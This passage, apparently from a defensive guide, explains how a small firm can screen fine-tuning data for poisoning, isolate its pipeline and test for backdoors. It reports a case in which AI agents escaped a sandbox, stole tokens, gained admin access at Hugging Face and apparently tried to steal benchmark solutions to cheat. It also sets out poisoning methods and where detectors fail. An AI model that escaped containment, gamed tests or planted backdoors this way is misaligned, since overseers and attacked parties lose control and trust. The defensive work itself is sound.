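As a rule of thumb, a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example needs a sample of about 3 divided by the poisoned share. That is 300 examples from the whole dataset, where 1% are poisoned, but only 60 from the vendor's work, where 5% are. At a minute per example, sampling only the vendor's work saves four hours, but it can't reveal a poisoned hub dataset, so each low-trust source needs its own sample.

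Writer numbers make sampling even more efficient. If one of the vendor's 20 writers produced all 100 poisoned examples and nothing else, a sample of one example from each writer would be certain to include a poisoned one. A more careful writer might poison only half of their 100 examples. A sample of five examples from each writer, 100 in all, would miss the poison about 3% of the time.

### Drawing a poisoned example and recognising it

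The formula assumes the reader recognises every poisoned example in the sample. If the reader recognises each one with probability r, the chance of finding nothing is roughly (1 − rK/N)^n. With 100 poisoned examples and a sample of 300, a reader who recognises half of them finds nothing 22% of the time. A reader who recognises one in ten finds nothing 74% of the time, the same as if the dataset had only ten poisoned examples and the reader recognised them all.

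Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the reader's chance of recognizing each poisoned example is independent of the others. A reader who wrongly thinks the policy allows a certain refund will probably approve every example of it, no matter how many they read. The reader therefore needs the refund policy and the facts that decide each case, such as the purchase date.

Nobody seems to have measured how well people recognise poisoned fine-tuning examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, the broadest recent evaluation of dataset filters, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) say that their most covert examples looked harmless to them, but they did not formally test human reviewers. The firm could test its own reader by having the engineer slip 20 forbidden refunds into the review copy and count how many the reader reports. The engineer would need to make sure that none of them reaches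 the training file. If the reader finds 14, r is about 0.7 for poison of that kind.

Reading all 10,000 examples at a minute each would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of one person's time. At an assumed $40 an hour, it would cost about $6,700, about three times the expected annual loss of $2,200 estimated earlier. Reading only the vendor's 2,000 examples would take about 33 hours and cost about $1,300.

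The firm can reduce the reading further by checking only the replies that grant refunds. If 40% of the vendor's replies do, that leaves 800, which take about 13 hours to read. This would miss poisoned examples with another purpose, such as recommending a rival's product.

Reading every example doesn't guarantee a clean dataset either. A reader who finds and deletes half of the 100 poisoned examples leaves 50 behind, and in the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 50 were enough for the attack to succeed. The first confirmed poisoned example is therefore most useful as a reason to investigate where it came from.

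### Searching for repeated and unusual text

The automated checks that need the least computation compare strings of text. One program finds exact and near duplicates, and another compares the frequency of each word or phrase with its frequency in a trusted dataset. Both run in minutes on an ordinary computer.

Word counts work very well against the simplest backdoors. Draganov and colleagues used them on a published dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". Their filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. On a separate clean dataset, it wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples.

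This success depends on the attacker repeating something odd. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) distinguishes poisoned responses that all contain the same name, those that all contain the same sentence, and those that each mention some member of a category, such as different animals. A phrase search could find the repeated name or sentence but would have little to count when the animal changes every time. In the attack by Sun and colleagues, the prompts contained only an ordinary task, with no trigger phrase to search for. Customer-support data also contains legitimate repetition, such as the standard greetings and apologies that staff paste in, so someone has to judge which repetitions are suspicious.

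A related filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It uses perplexity, which is *e* raised to the model's average loss per token, so odd strings score high. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used GPT-2, an old and small model, to score poisoned and clean examples for three tasks. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for one task and none for the other two. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. For one task, its median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for the clean examples.

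Filters that discard examples that are hard for a model to learn can fail in the same way. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, the same proportions as the support firm's. Throwing out the half with the highest loss during training removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than throwing out half at random. The firm would lose nearly 5,000 good examples and still have 52 poisoned ones.

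### Looking for phrases that predict the answer

A common phrase can still be suspicious if it always comes with the same decision. For every phrase in the customers' messages, a program can compare how often replies grant a refund when the phrase is present with how often they do overall. This requires labeling each reply by whether it grants a refund, after which the calculation takes minutes.

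Suppose 40% of all replies grant refunds, and one phrase appears in 100 messages, all of them followed by a refund. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.4^100, which is effectively zero. If the phrase appeared in only ten messages, the probability would be 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. In a dataset with 20,000 different phrases that each appear ten times, about two would be followed by a refund every time just by chance, which makes the poison hard to distinguish from noise.

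Many of the strongest results will be harmless. For example, "arrived broken" should predict a refund. The reviewer is looking for phrases that predict a refund without justifying it. The test works poorly when the trigger is a topic that customers can raise in many different words, or when nobody can label the bad outcome. It would have found the date trigger in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues only if someone had already identified the flawed code.

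There is little published evidence on how well this test works for current language models, so the firm shouldn't assume a detection rate. The test is still worth running, especially with the writer's number in place of the phrase, because a writer whose customers nearly always get refunds would stand out even if the messages had nothing else in common.

### Grouping examples by their effect inside the model

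When a language model processes an example, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text at each stage. Examples with similar content tend to produce similar activations, so a clustering program may put the poisoned examples in their own group. Other methods compare the examples' gradients.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compared two clustering methods with one of their own. CUBE clusters activations and GraCeFul clusters gradients. GradSentry instead scores each example separately by how widely its gradient spreads over different directions. It measures the gradient's strength in its 16 main directions, converts these strengths to shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1, and calculates:

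score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response from each one.

They tested all three on Llama-2-7B with four question-and-answer datasets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples. One example in ten was poisoned, and its response ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, several words in different places, or a biblical writing style.

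| Method | Poisoned examples found | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned | Clean examples removed when there was no poison | Time per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 19–55% | 27% | 4–16 minutes |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | about 100% | 21% | 3–10 minutes |
| GradSentry | 100% | 54–100% | 3% | 2–3 minutes |

The fourth column, an average over the four datasets, matters most to a team that doesn't know whether anyone has attacked it. At those rates, a team with 10,000 clean examples would discard about 2,700, 2,100 or 300 of them. The clustering methods were also unreliable when poison was sparse or the dataset was small, because a few examples don't form a stable group. GradSentry still found all the poison when it made up 1% of the data.

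These results come from poison that made the model produce the same abrupt piece of text each time. The support firm's poisoned replies read like its legitimate ones and may have much more ordinary gradients. Anomaly detectors can miss poison that resembles legitimate data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, written as ordinary, relevant question-and-answer pairs, into 5,040 benign ones and tested three detectors, each set to flag 2% of the data. Most configurations found none of the poison, though flagging at random would have caught about two examples.

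### Asking a language model to review the data

A language model can read every example, flag the suspicious ones, and explain why. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini first look through 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and then flag the examples that matched them. On the "BadMagick" data, it caught every poisoned example but also wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones, partly because some of those contained objectionable text. On their clean comparison dataset, it flagged 7.8% of the examples.

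Even with a false-alarm rate of 6%, the filter saves a lot of reading. If it caught all 100 of the support firm's poisoned examples, it would also flag 594 of the 9,900 clean ones. A person could check those 694 examples in under 12 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole dataset, and about one in seven would be poisoned.

How well a model finds poisoned examples depends heavily on what it is told to look for. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tried Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, and GPT-4o as a judge of harm. They flagged 76% to 99% of the examples in datasets full of plainly bad medical or financial advice. On datasets that taught a false but harmless-sounding fact, Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples and GPT-4o at most 1.2%. Training on some of that data still made models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

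A general safety filter would probably do no better on the support firm's polite refunds, so the firm should give the reviewing model its refund policy and ask whether each reply follows that policy. This task differs from the ones in these studies, so their detection rates don't apply, and the firm would have to measure its own using planted examples. The reviewing model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so it should not be able to edit or approve the data.

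### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Influence estimates start from something the model does and rank the training examples by how much each contributed. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but 10,000 examples would need 10,000 training runs. Influence functions approximate the result from gradients:

influence of example z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

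Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, ∇φ is how φ changes with each parameter, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. Computing with H takes a lot of time and memory when the model has billions of parameters.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for ranking training examples by their influence on a given output. The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned with a short trigger word. Given a bad output that the trigger had produced, most of the older methods ranked poisoned examples little better than chance. At best, 24% of an older method's top ten examples were poisoned. The paper's new method, RepT, compares each training example with the bad output, using the model's activations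 at the end of the prompt and the correction needed at the start of the response. Over 99% of its top 250 examples were poisoned. In a related test on Llama-2-7B with low-rank adapters, RepT took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for classic influence functions.

However, RepT needs a bad output to trace. The support firm has none before training, and afterwards it would have to come across the trigger to get one. Influence estimates are therefore of little use for screening a new delivery, but they could be very useful for investigating a suspicious refund.

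Influence scores may also be unnecessary when the harm is visible. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied which harmful examples do most to cause emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from narrow training. Influence scores identified these examples, but so did a simple rating of how harmful each example was. Scores from one model also worked on others, though less well.

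### Comparing examples with the model's own answers

Surprising responses change a model most, so a team can have the base model answer each prompt and look at where the training responses differ from its answers. With persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 in work with Anthropic, a team can make this comparison for one character trait at a time, such as dishonesty.

To build a persona vector, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, average the model's activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. The screening score for a training example is then:

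score = v · (activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response)

The dot product measures how far the difference points along v. A high score suggests that training on the example would push the model towards the trait. According to Lambert, this method can catch examples that content filters based on language models miss.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, timed the method at 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, most of it spent generating the model's own answers. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds. At those speeds, the support firm's 10,000 examples would take 24 minutes with the method, or a little over three hours with influence functions. Leaving out the model's own answers cut the time to 57 seconds per 1,000, but this shortcut sometimes failed completely when the training data was about a subject far from the trait, such as mistakes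 in mathematics. The full comparison was also less reliable than influence functions on such data.

Half of the examples in each of Kowal and colleagues' test datasets were bad, compared with 1% in the support firm's data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found another weakness when they taught a model the same false facts in two ways. Some training examples asserted the fact, and others described a world in which it was true. The assertions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Both kinds of example had raised persona vector scores for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but the scores were similar, so they helped detect the falsehoods but didn't predict how much misalignment each kind would cause.

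No standard persona corresponds to "pays refunds that the policy forbids", so the support firm could make a cruder comparison. It could give the base model the refund policy, have it decide every case, and send a person the examples where the model's decision differs from the training reply. Many differences will be legitimate, because the firm is fine-tuning the model to change its answers.

### When every example looks harmless

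All of these methods work best when something is wrong with the individual example. But harmful effects can also come from examples that each look harmless. Subliminal learning is the purest case. In the original experiments, published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any response containing anything except numbers and separators, so a reviewer would find no mention of an animal in the remaining data. They then fine-tuned a student model on that data, without giving it the instruction, and asked for its favourite animal. The student often named the teacher's.

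The teacher and student had to start as copies of the same model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4o, the effect nearly vanished. This condition limits the risk for the support firm. Its 1,500 generated examples would pose the most risk if they came from a model related to its own base model.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in open models with low-rank adapters, but it disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9% without them. The second figure is close to the 8.9% for an untuned model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. The title may be an overstatement, though, because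 Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public.

Draganov and colleagues removed the main limitation by using ordinary instructions and short answers instead of numbers. Their teacher model favoured a person, country or religion, and filters deleted every answer that seemed to refer to it. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Ronald Reagan in 74% of answers to questions about its favourites, compared with none after training on clean data. The table shows how much of this covert poison three filters caught.

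| Teacher's preference | Word counts | Language model | Language model with a full description of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Reagan | 4.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 4.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The filters flagged about as many clean examples as poisoned ones, so they performed little better than chance. Clustering and related methods also failed, and having another model reword every answer weakened the poison's effect but didn't reliably remove it. A full description did help the language model detect a different kind of poison, a collection of harmless facts matching Hitler's biography, where it caught every example. This suggests that some such datasets are detectable once a reviewer knows what the examples describe when taken together.

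This attack is a much smaller threat to the support firm than the table suggests. In most of the experiments, all the training data was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share, not the number of poisoned examples. Someone who controlled only 1% of the dataset would probably achieve little. The attacks in the experiments planted preferences, and it is unclear whether the same method could also teach an agent to issue a particular refund.

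*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) implies that checking examples one at a time can't be relied on to keep harmful behaviour out of a model. Reviewing each delivery separately has a similar weakness, since Clarke and colleagues found poison that took effect only after clean data was added.

### An order of work for a small team

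The support firm is mainly worried about poisoned examples that break the firm's own rules, which a knowledgeable reader can recognise. It should therefore begin with quick searches and spend most of its time on the vendor's replies that grant refunds. The times below allow a minute per example, and assume that 40% of the vendor's replies grant refunds and that the reviewing model flags 6% of the examples it checks.

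| Check, in order | Sources | Time | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates, odd phrases, and phrases or writers that predict refunds | All | 1 hour | A pattern that favours refunds and has no business reason |
| Read five examples from each writer | Vendor | Under 2 hours | Two forbidden refunds by one writer |
| Read 60 examples from each source | Tickets, generated, hub | 3 hours | Two similar violations in one source |
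| Read every reply that grants a refund | Vendor | 13 hours | Forbidden refunds that share a writer, product or phrase |
| Have a language model apply the refund policy, then read what it flags | Tickets, generated, hub | 8 hours | Forbidden refunds that share a source or feature |

This takes three to four days in total. For the tickets, the team should also compare the numbers of granted and refused refunds with those in the support system, because reading can't reveal examples that someone has deleted. If the engineer can run clustering, the team can also use it, but only to choose what a person reads next.

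The threshold in the table is usually two violations because honest writers make mistakes. If a careful writer gets 1% of refunds wrong, the chance of two or more errors in five examples is about 0.1% for that writer, and about 2% for at least one of 20 such writers. The reader should still check everything else by a writer after finding a single forbidden refund, which takes less than two hours.

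Stopping means nobody trains on the dataset, even after someone deletes the bad examples. The senior support agent withholds approval. The firm keeps the original file, sets aside everything from the same writer or source, and asks the vendor for an explanation. Training can go ahead once the team has explained the pattern, or has replaced the affected part and repeated the checks on the new version.

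If the review finds no reason to stop, the firm can approve the data for training but shouldn't describe it as clean. Li and colleagues found in their survey of fine-tuning security that defences built for one phase rarely stop attacks from another, so the finished model needs its own tests.

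## Isolating the systems that process data and train the model

Software has to open a file before anyone can review the examples in it or train on them, and a malicious file can make that software run an attacker's program. On a machine with the necessary access, that program could rewrite the firm's tickets, alter the training code or replace the finished model, so the attacker wouldn't need a dishonest writer at the vendor.

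### How opening a file can run code

A plain text file of prompts and replies contains nothing for a computer to execute. The danger usually comes from what surrounds the text.

A loader is a program that reads a dataset and turns it into training examples. Some datasets come with a loader written by their publisher. Running it gives a stranger's code all the permissions of the person who started it.

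Other datasets rely on a general-purpose loader and a configuration file, which specifies where the data is and how to read it. Some configuration files contain templates with placeholders that the loader fills in by evaluating short expressions. If the loader doesn't restrict these expressions, they can include commands. A dataset can also direct the loader to another file on the same machine, such as one that holds passwords, and the contents then appear in the output as if they were data.

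Model files carry a similar risk. Python's pickle format, for years the usual way to save a model, rebuilds saved objects by following instructions in the file, and those instructions can start any program. The newer safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. This removes the risk of hidden code, but the model can still have a backdoor because backdoors are stored in the numbers.

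### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload, partly to show previews of them on its website. In July 2026 an intruder used this service to get into the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

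OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Hugging Face, the victim, gives its fullest account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face concludes that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions.

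The agents first had to get out of OpenAI's sandbox, an isolated test environment with no direct internet connection. The sandbox could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and from 8 July the agents exploited a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset, all belonging to accounts with permission to write to the platform.

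Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that pointed to files outside itself. Hugging Face processes uploads with programs called workers. Within three minutes, one worker had followed the pointer, read its own settings, including passwords, and returned them as if they were rows of data. None of the attacker's code ran at this stage. Later that day, a template in another dataset made a worker run commands.

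Hugging Face's first disclosure had described both routes as ways of running code. The correction matters because a team that only stopped datasets from running code would have left the first route open. Hugging Face checked the web addresses in datasets against an approved list. According to the security company Elastic, this defeated the agents' earlier attempts to get credentials from the cloud provider's internal service. The list did not cover files on the worker itself.

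Once they controlled a worker, the agents could use that internal service, the metadata service, to take on the identity of the underlying machine. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the mistakes that helped them go further. A configuration error gave a shared account full administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines that one system manages). Hugging Face also kept the key for signing login tokens where the agents could read it, so they could make valid tokens. A stolen VPN key gave them access to the internal network. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 workers and went from the first worker to administrator access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

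Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and its published software packages passed verification. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to contain material from ExploitGym and a related test. The agents did write to the platform, using public datasets to pass commands and stolen files to each other.

The accounts differ on changes to the company's source code. According to noze's summary of the timeline, a review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI later reported that an agent had modified a private code repository and proposed a change, which triggered an automated job. Nobody merged or released the change. OpenAI's version is probably more accurate because it is later and more specific. Fortune (2026) dates OpenAI's report to 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis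 the same day, though OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

This was theft, not data poisoning, but the agents could probably have used the 14 tokens to edit the token owners' datasets. Only teams that had pinned a revision would have been safe from those edits.

The support firm is less exposed than Hugging Face, which has to open files from anyone with an account, and it is unlikely to face an attacker this capable. However, most of what went wrong after the first worker was compromised was ordinary misconfiguration, which a small firm is at least as likely to have.

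### LiteLLM and Mercor

An attacker can also get in through the software on the training machine. A typical training program depends on dozens of free third-party packages, and each runs with the program's full permissions.

In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group had earlier compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's login. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys, including those for cloud storage and databases. One of them ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

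The Next Web reports that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, which averages about 90,000 downloads every 40 minutes, though many of those would have been of older versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* reports damage to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but these two figures come from an AI-generated summary and are weak evidence.

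One victim was Mercor, a training-data supplier whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The best source on what Mercor confirmed is Nolan (2026), *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor, along with thousands of other companies | Mercor confirmed it |
| Meta paused its work with Mercor | Press reports, with no public comment from Meta |
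| The intruders took up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed it |
| The breach exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people | A lawsuit alleges it |
| The breach exposed clients' datasets and details of their AI projects | Unconfirmed reports |

The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding, but attributes its breakdown to court filings and the hackers' claims. Nolan attributes the total to Lapsus$, and Mercor did not answer specific questions about the group's claims.

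Neither account suggests that anyone changed Mercor's training data, and even the claims by Lapsus$ describe only theft. But passwords for storage and databases often give write access as well as read access. An intruder who could write to a supplier's files could alter examples for several AI companies at once, and stolen project instructions would help the intruder make the changes convincing.

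If the support firm's vendor announces a breach, the firm should ask whether the intruder could write to the files and, if so, from what date. It can then reread everything the vendor has delivered since then.

### Nine controls and the stage each one blocks

The order below roughly follows a file from download to release.

| Control | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| 1. Forbid datasets and models from running their own code | A malicious loader or template |
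| 2. Accept only simple formats, such as plain text for data and safetensors for models | Code hidden in a file |
| 3. Open each source in a disposable worker without secrets or network access | Theft of passwords, contact with the attacker, changes to other sources |
| 4. Pin every software package and verify its hash | A compromised update |
| 5. Use separate accounts for intake, training, testing and release | Movement from one system to the next |
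| 6. Issue credentials that expire within hours | Later use of a stolen password |
| 7. Make approved data read-only | Changes between approval and training |
| 8. Sign the finished model | A swap between training and release |
| 9. Send logs to a separate system | An intrusion that nobody notices or can reconstruct |

The first two controls take almost no effort. Loading software often has a setting that lets a dataset or model run its own code, and the firm should leave it off. If the hub's 500 examples can't be loaded with the setting off, the firm can ask the publisher for a plain copy or do without them, since they are only 5% of the dataset.

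The disposable worker is there in case the first two controls fail. Software that reads a file can have bugs even when the file format cannot contain code. OpenAI reports that in the July intrusion, one specially made file caused a Hugging Face worker to return part of its memory. The worker should therefore hold nothing worth stealing. A virtual machine is a better choice than a container because containers share the host's operating-system kernel. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code.

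Network isolation has to cover internal services too. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server meant partly to reduce direct contact with the internet. The support firm can avoid this risk by installing the packages first, then disconnecting the worker, and then attaching a disk with the data. It should also block the metadata service, as Hugging Face did after the incident.

If a machine needs internet access, the firm should let it contact only a short list of approved addresses. Blocking a list of forbidden sites would not have stopped these agents, because they communicated through well-known public services, including Hugging Face itself.

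The firm can pin software as well as datasets. It records the exact version and hash of each package, and installation fails if the file differs. A team that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious ones. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is itself malicious, so the firm should also wait a week or so before adopting an update, unless the update fixes an urgent security flaw. LiteLLM's malicious versions were removed in less time than that.

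Names are not enough to identify software safely. During the July events, an agent got OpenAI's package server to store a malicious container image (a ready-made bundle of software) under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A machine that requested the trusted image by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

Using separate accounts limits what an intruder can do with one stolen password. The training account, for example, should be able to read approved data but not change it or release a model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that in the Hugging Face case, exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack once the intruder could run code. It recommends giving each account only the permissions it needs and using short-lived credentials.

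A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a public dataset the next day, but an intruder who has the signing key can make new tokens at any time. The firm should therefore keep its signing keys, including those for data and models, off the machines that open files or run training.

A signature on the finished model lets the release system confirm that it is deploying the file the tester examined. But if an intruder controlled the training machine, the firm would be signing an already compromised model.

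Logs are useful only if someone reads them and has the authority to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's workers, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the package server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face's tools also raised alerts during the attack, but according to noze, the company's systems did not connect those alerts or raise their priority as they should have.

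Elastic recommends watching for a few outcomes instead of trying to recognise every technique:

- A data worker starts a command shell or a download tool.
- A program collects passwords or keys.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A program contacts an unfamiliar destination.

These alerts are easier to interpret on a worker that does one job. If that job doesn't require network access, a single connection attempt justifies stopping the process. The firm should also decide in advance how it would analyse the logs. Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face because its logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own machines.

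### What RAND's list adds and leaves general

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, recommends many of the same measures. For fine-tuning, it lists isolating the training environment, restricting access by role, simulating attacks and monitoring training loss. For evaluation, it adds checking the model's code and the test data for tampering. A small team could easily overlook the test data, but an attacker who can edit it can remove the tests that would reveal a backdoor.

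RAND gives a one-line instruction and a short reason for each control, but no procedure. It recommends dividing the training environment without specifying where the boundaries should go or which account may write to which folder. It warns about poor management of software packages but doesn't mention pinned versions or hashes. None of its controls for this phase specifically covers loaders or file formats, which the support firm should check first.

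Two of the controls are less effective against poisoning than the list implies. RAND suggests monitoring training loss for signs of poisoning, but in *SilentCall* the losses barely differed between runs that learned the backdoor well and runs that didn't. RAND also says anonymisation makes poisoning less likely. Masking customers' names protects their privacy, but it would leave all of the support firm's forbidden refunds in the training data.

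### What a managed service takes over

With a managed fine-tuning service, the provider runs the training machines, installs the software and keeps customers' jobs separate. Such services typically accept only text in a fixed layout, which makes it hard to run code through an uploaded file. This is a considerable advantage for a firm without a security specialist.

The firm still has to open the raw files from the vendor and the hub to convert them to that layout, usually on its own machines. It therefore needs the disposable worker either way, and the worker still does everything except run the training.

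The firm's account with the provider now needs the most protection. Programs log in with an API key, and anyone who stole one might be able to upload a different dataset, start a new training job or direct the support agent to another model. If the provider allows it, the firm should use one key for training and another, with fewer permissions, for the live agent. It should also record the uploaded file's hash, the training job's ID and the resulting model's ID, so it can check that the agent is using the model from the approved run.

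A customer usually can't inspect the provider's machines and has to trust that the job ran as described. Large providers can normally afford better security than small firms, but they make mistakes too. The July intrusion began inside OpenAI's research environment, and the agents later gained administrator access to some of the company's own systems. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

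### One malicious file in four zones

The support firm could divide its pipeline into four zones, each with its own account.

| Zone | Can read | Can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Raw files from one source | A holding area for that source | None |
| Training | Approved data, base model | The new model | None |
| Testing | The new model, the tests | Test results | None |
| Release | Signed model, test results | The live support agent | The support system only |

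Data moves from the holding area to the training zone only after both people have approved it. All four zones send their logs to a system where they can add entries but not delete any. A separate machine downloads files from the internet and never opens them.

Suppose the 500 examples from the public hub include a configuration file with a malicious template. The firm's loader doesn't evaluate templates, so it should stop with an error, but suppose a bug in the loader lets the template's code run anyway.

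The code searches the worker for passwords and finds none. It tries to contact the attacker, but the worker has no network access, and the attempt triggers an alert. It can't reach the tickets or the vendor's examples, because separate workers process them. The code can rewrite the 500 hub examples, but the publisher could have poisoned those anyway. The engineer saves the logs, deletes the worker and its output, and rejects the dataset.

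If one worker handled all four sources instead, the code could insert 100 forbidden refunds into the firm's 6,000 tickets, its most trusted source, before anyone had approved or hashed them. Under the earlier review plan, the senior support agent reads a random 60 tickets. That sample would miss all 100 poisoned examples about 36% of the time, compared with 4% for a sample of 60 from the vendor's 2,000. If the later checks missed them too, both people would sign the altered file and every hash would match.

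The damage would be worse if the engineer opened the file on a laptop that held the passwords for storage and release. The code could copy those passwords, and the attacker could wait for an approved model to pass its tests and then replace it in the live agent. Checking the training data would not reveal the replacement, because the attacker had never changed the data.

The four zones would not stop the vendor's 100 poisoned examples, because the examples contain no code to block. By the time the model reached the testing zone, it would already have been trained on them.

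## Testing the fine-tuned model for hidden behaviour

Once a model has trained on poisoned examples, testing it is the firm's last chance to catch a backdoor before launch. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to this because their prompts rarely activate a backdoor. But unlike someone testing a downloaded model, the firm has the data the model learned the behaviour from and can use it to build test prompts.

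### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends the model 300 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other test sizes, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

That limit applies only to the kind of prompt the tester used. If a trigger occurs in one natural prompt in 10,000, a test of 300 natural prompts has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999^300) of including it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 prompts. Yet an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would receive the trigger about once every ten days. If the trigger is something no ordinary customer would write, and a thief plans to type it, testing with more natural prompts won't reveal it.

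Watching the training loss is not a reliable way to detect a backdoor. It can reveal a broken run, such as when the loss never falls, or when it jumps as the program reaches a corrupted file. A loss much lower on the training data than on held-out examples suggests that the model is memorising. But suppose one poisoned reply has a loss of 3 per token and the other 31 examples in its batch have a loss of 1. The poisoned reply raises the batch average only from 1 to 1.06, and ordinary batches probably differ by more than that. If the held-out examples come from the same dataset, they contain the same poison, so a falling loss on them may partly show how well the model is learning the backdoor.

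### Comparing with the base model and a control

The tester should first give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompts. These should cover safety (harmful requests the model should refuse), task quality (support questions with known answers) and tool use (refund requests that test whether the agent refunds the right amount to the right account). Both models need the refund policy in their instructions, since the base model was not trained on it.

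This comparison shows what fine-tuning changed but not why. Harmless training data can also weaken safeguards, as it did in the ordinary models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

To narrow down the cause, the firm trains a control model with the same settings on only the 8,000 examples that did not come from the vendor. Both models have learned the same job, so a difference between them probably comes from the vendor's examples.

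Suppose the tester sends both models 300 requests that the policy forbids. The full model pays 12 that the control refuses, and the control pays 2 that the full model refuses. If the two models were equally prone to error, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. The tester should then read the 12 cases and look for what they have in common. Two training runs on identical data can also differ by chance, so each version is worth training two or three times.

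The control has to keep the rest of the data mixture, because some poison works only alongside clean data. When Clarke and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a 30,000-example dataset, the rate of German answers to the trigger peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with a control can't reveal a trigger that none of the test prompts contain, because the two models will respond alike. It also can't expose a flaw in the base model, since both models inherit it.

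### Prompts taken from the training data

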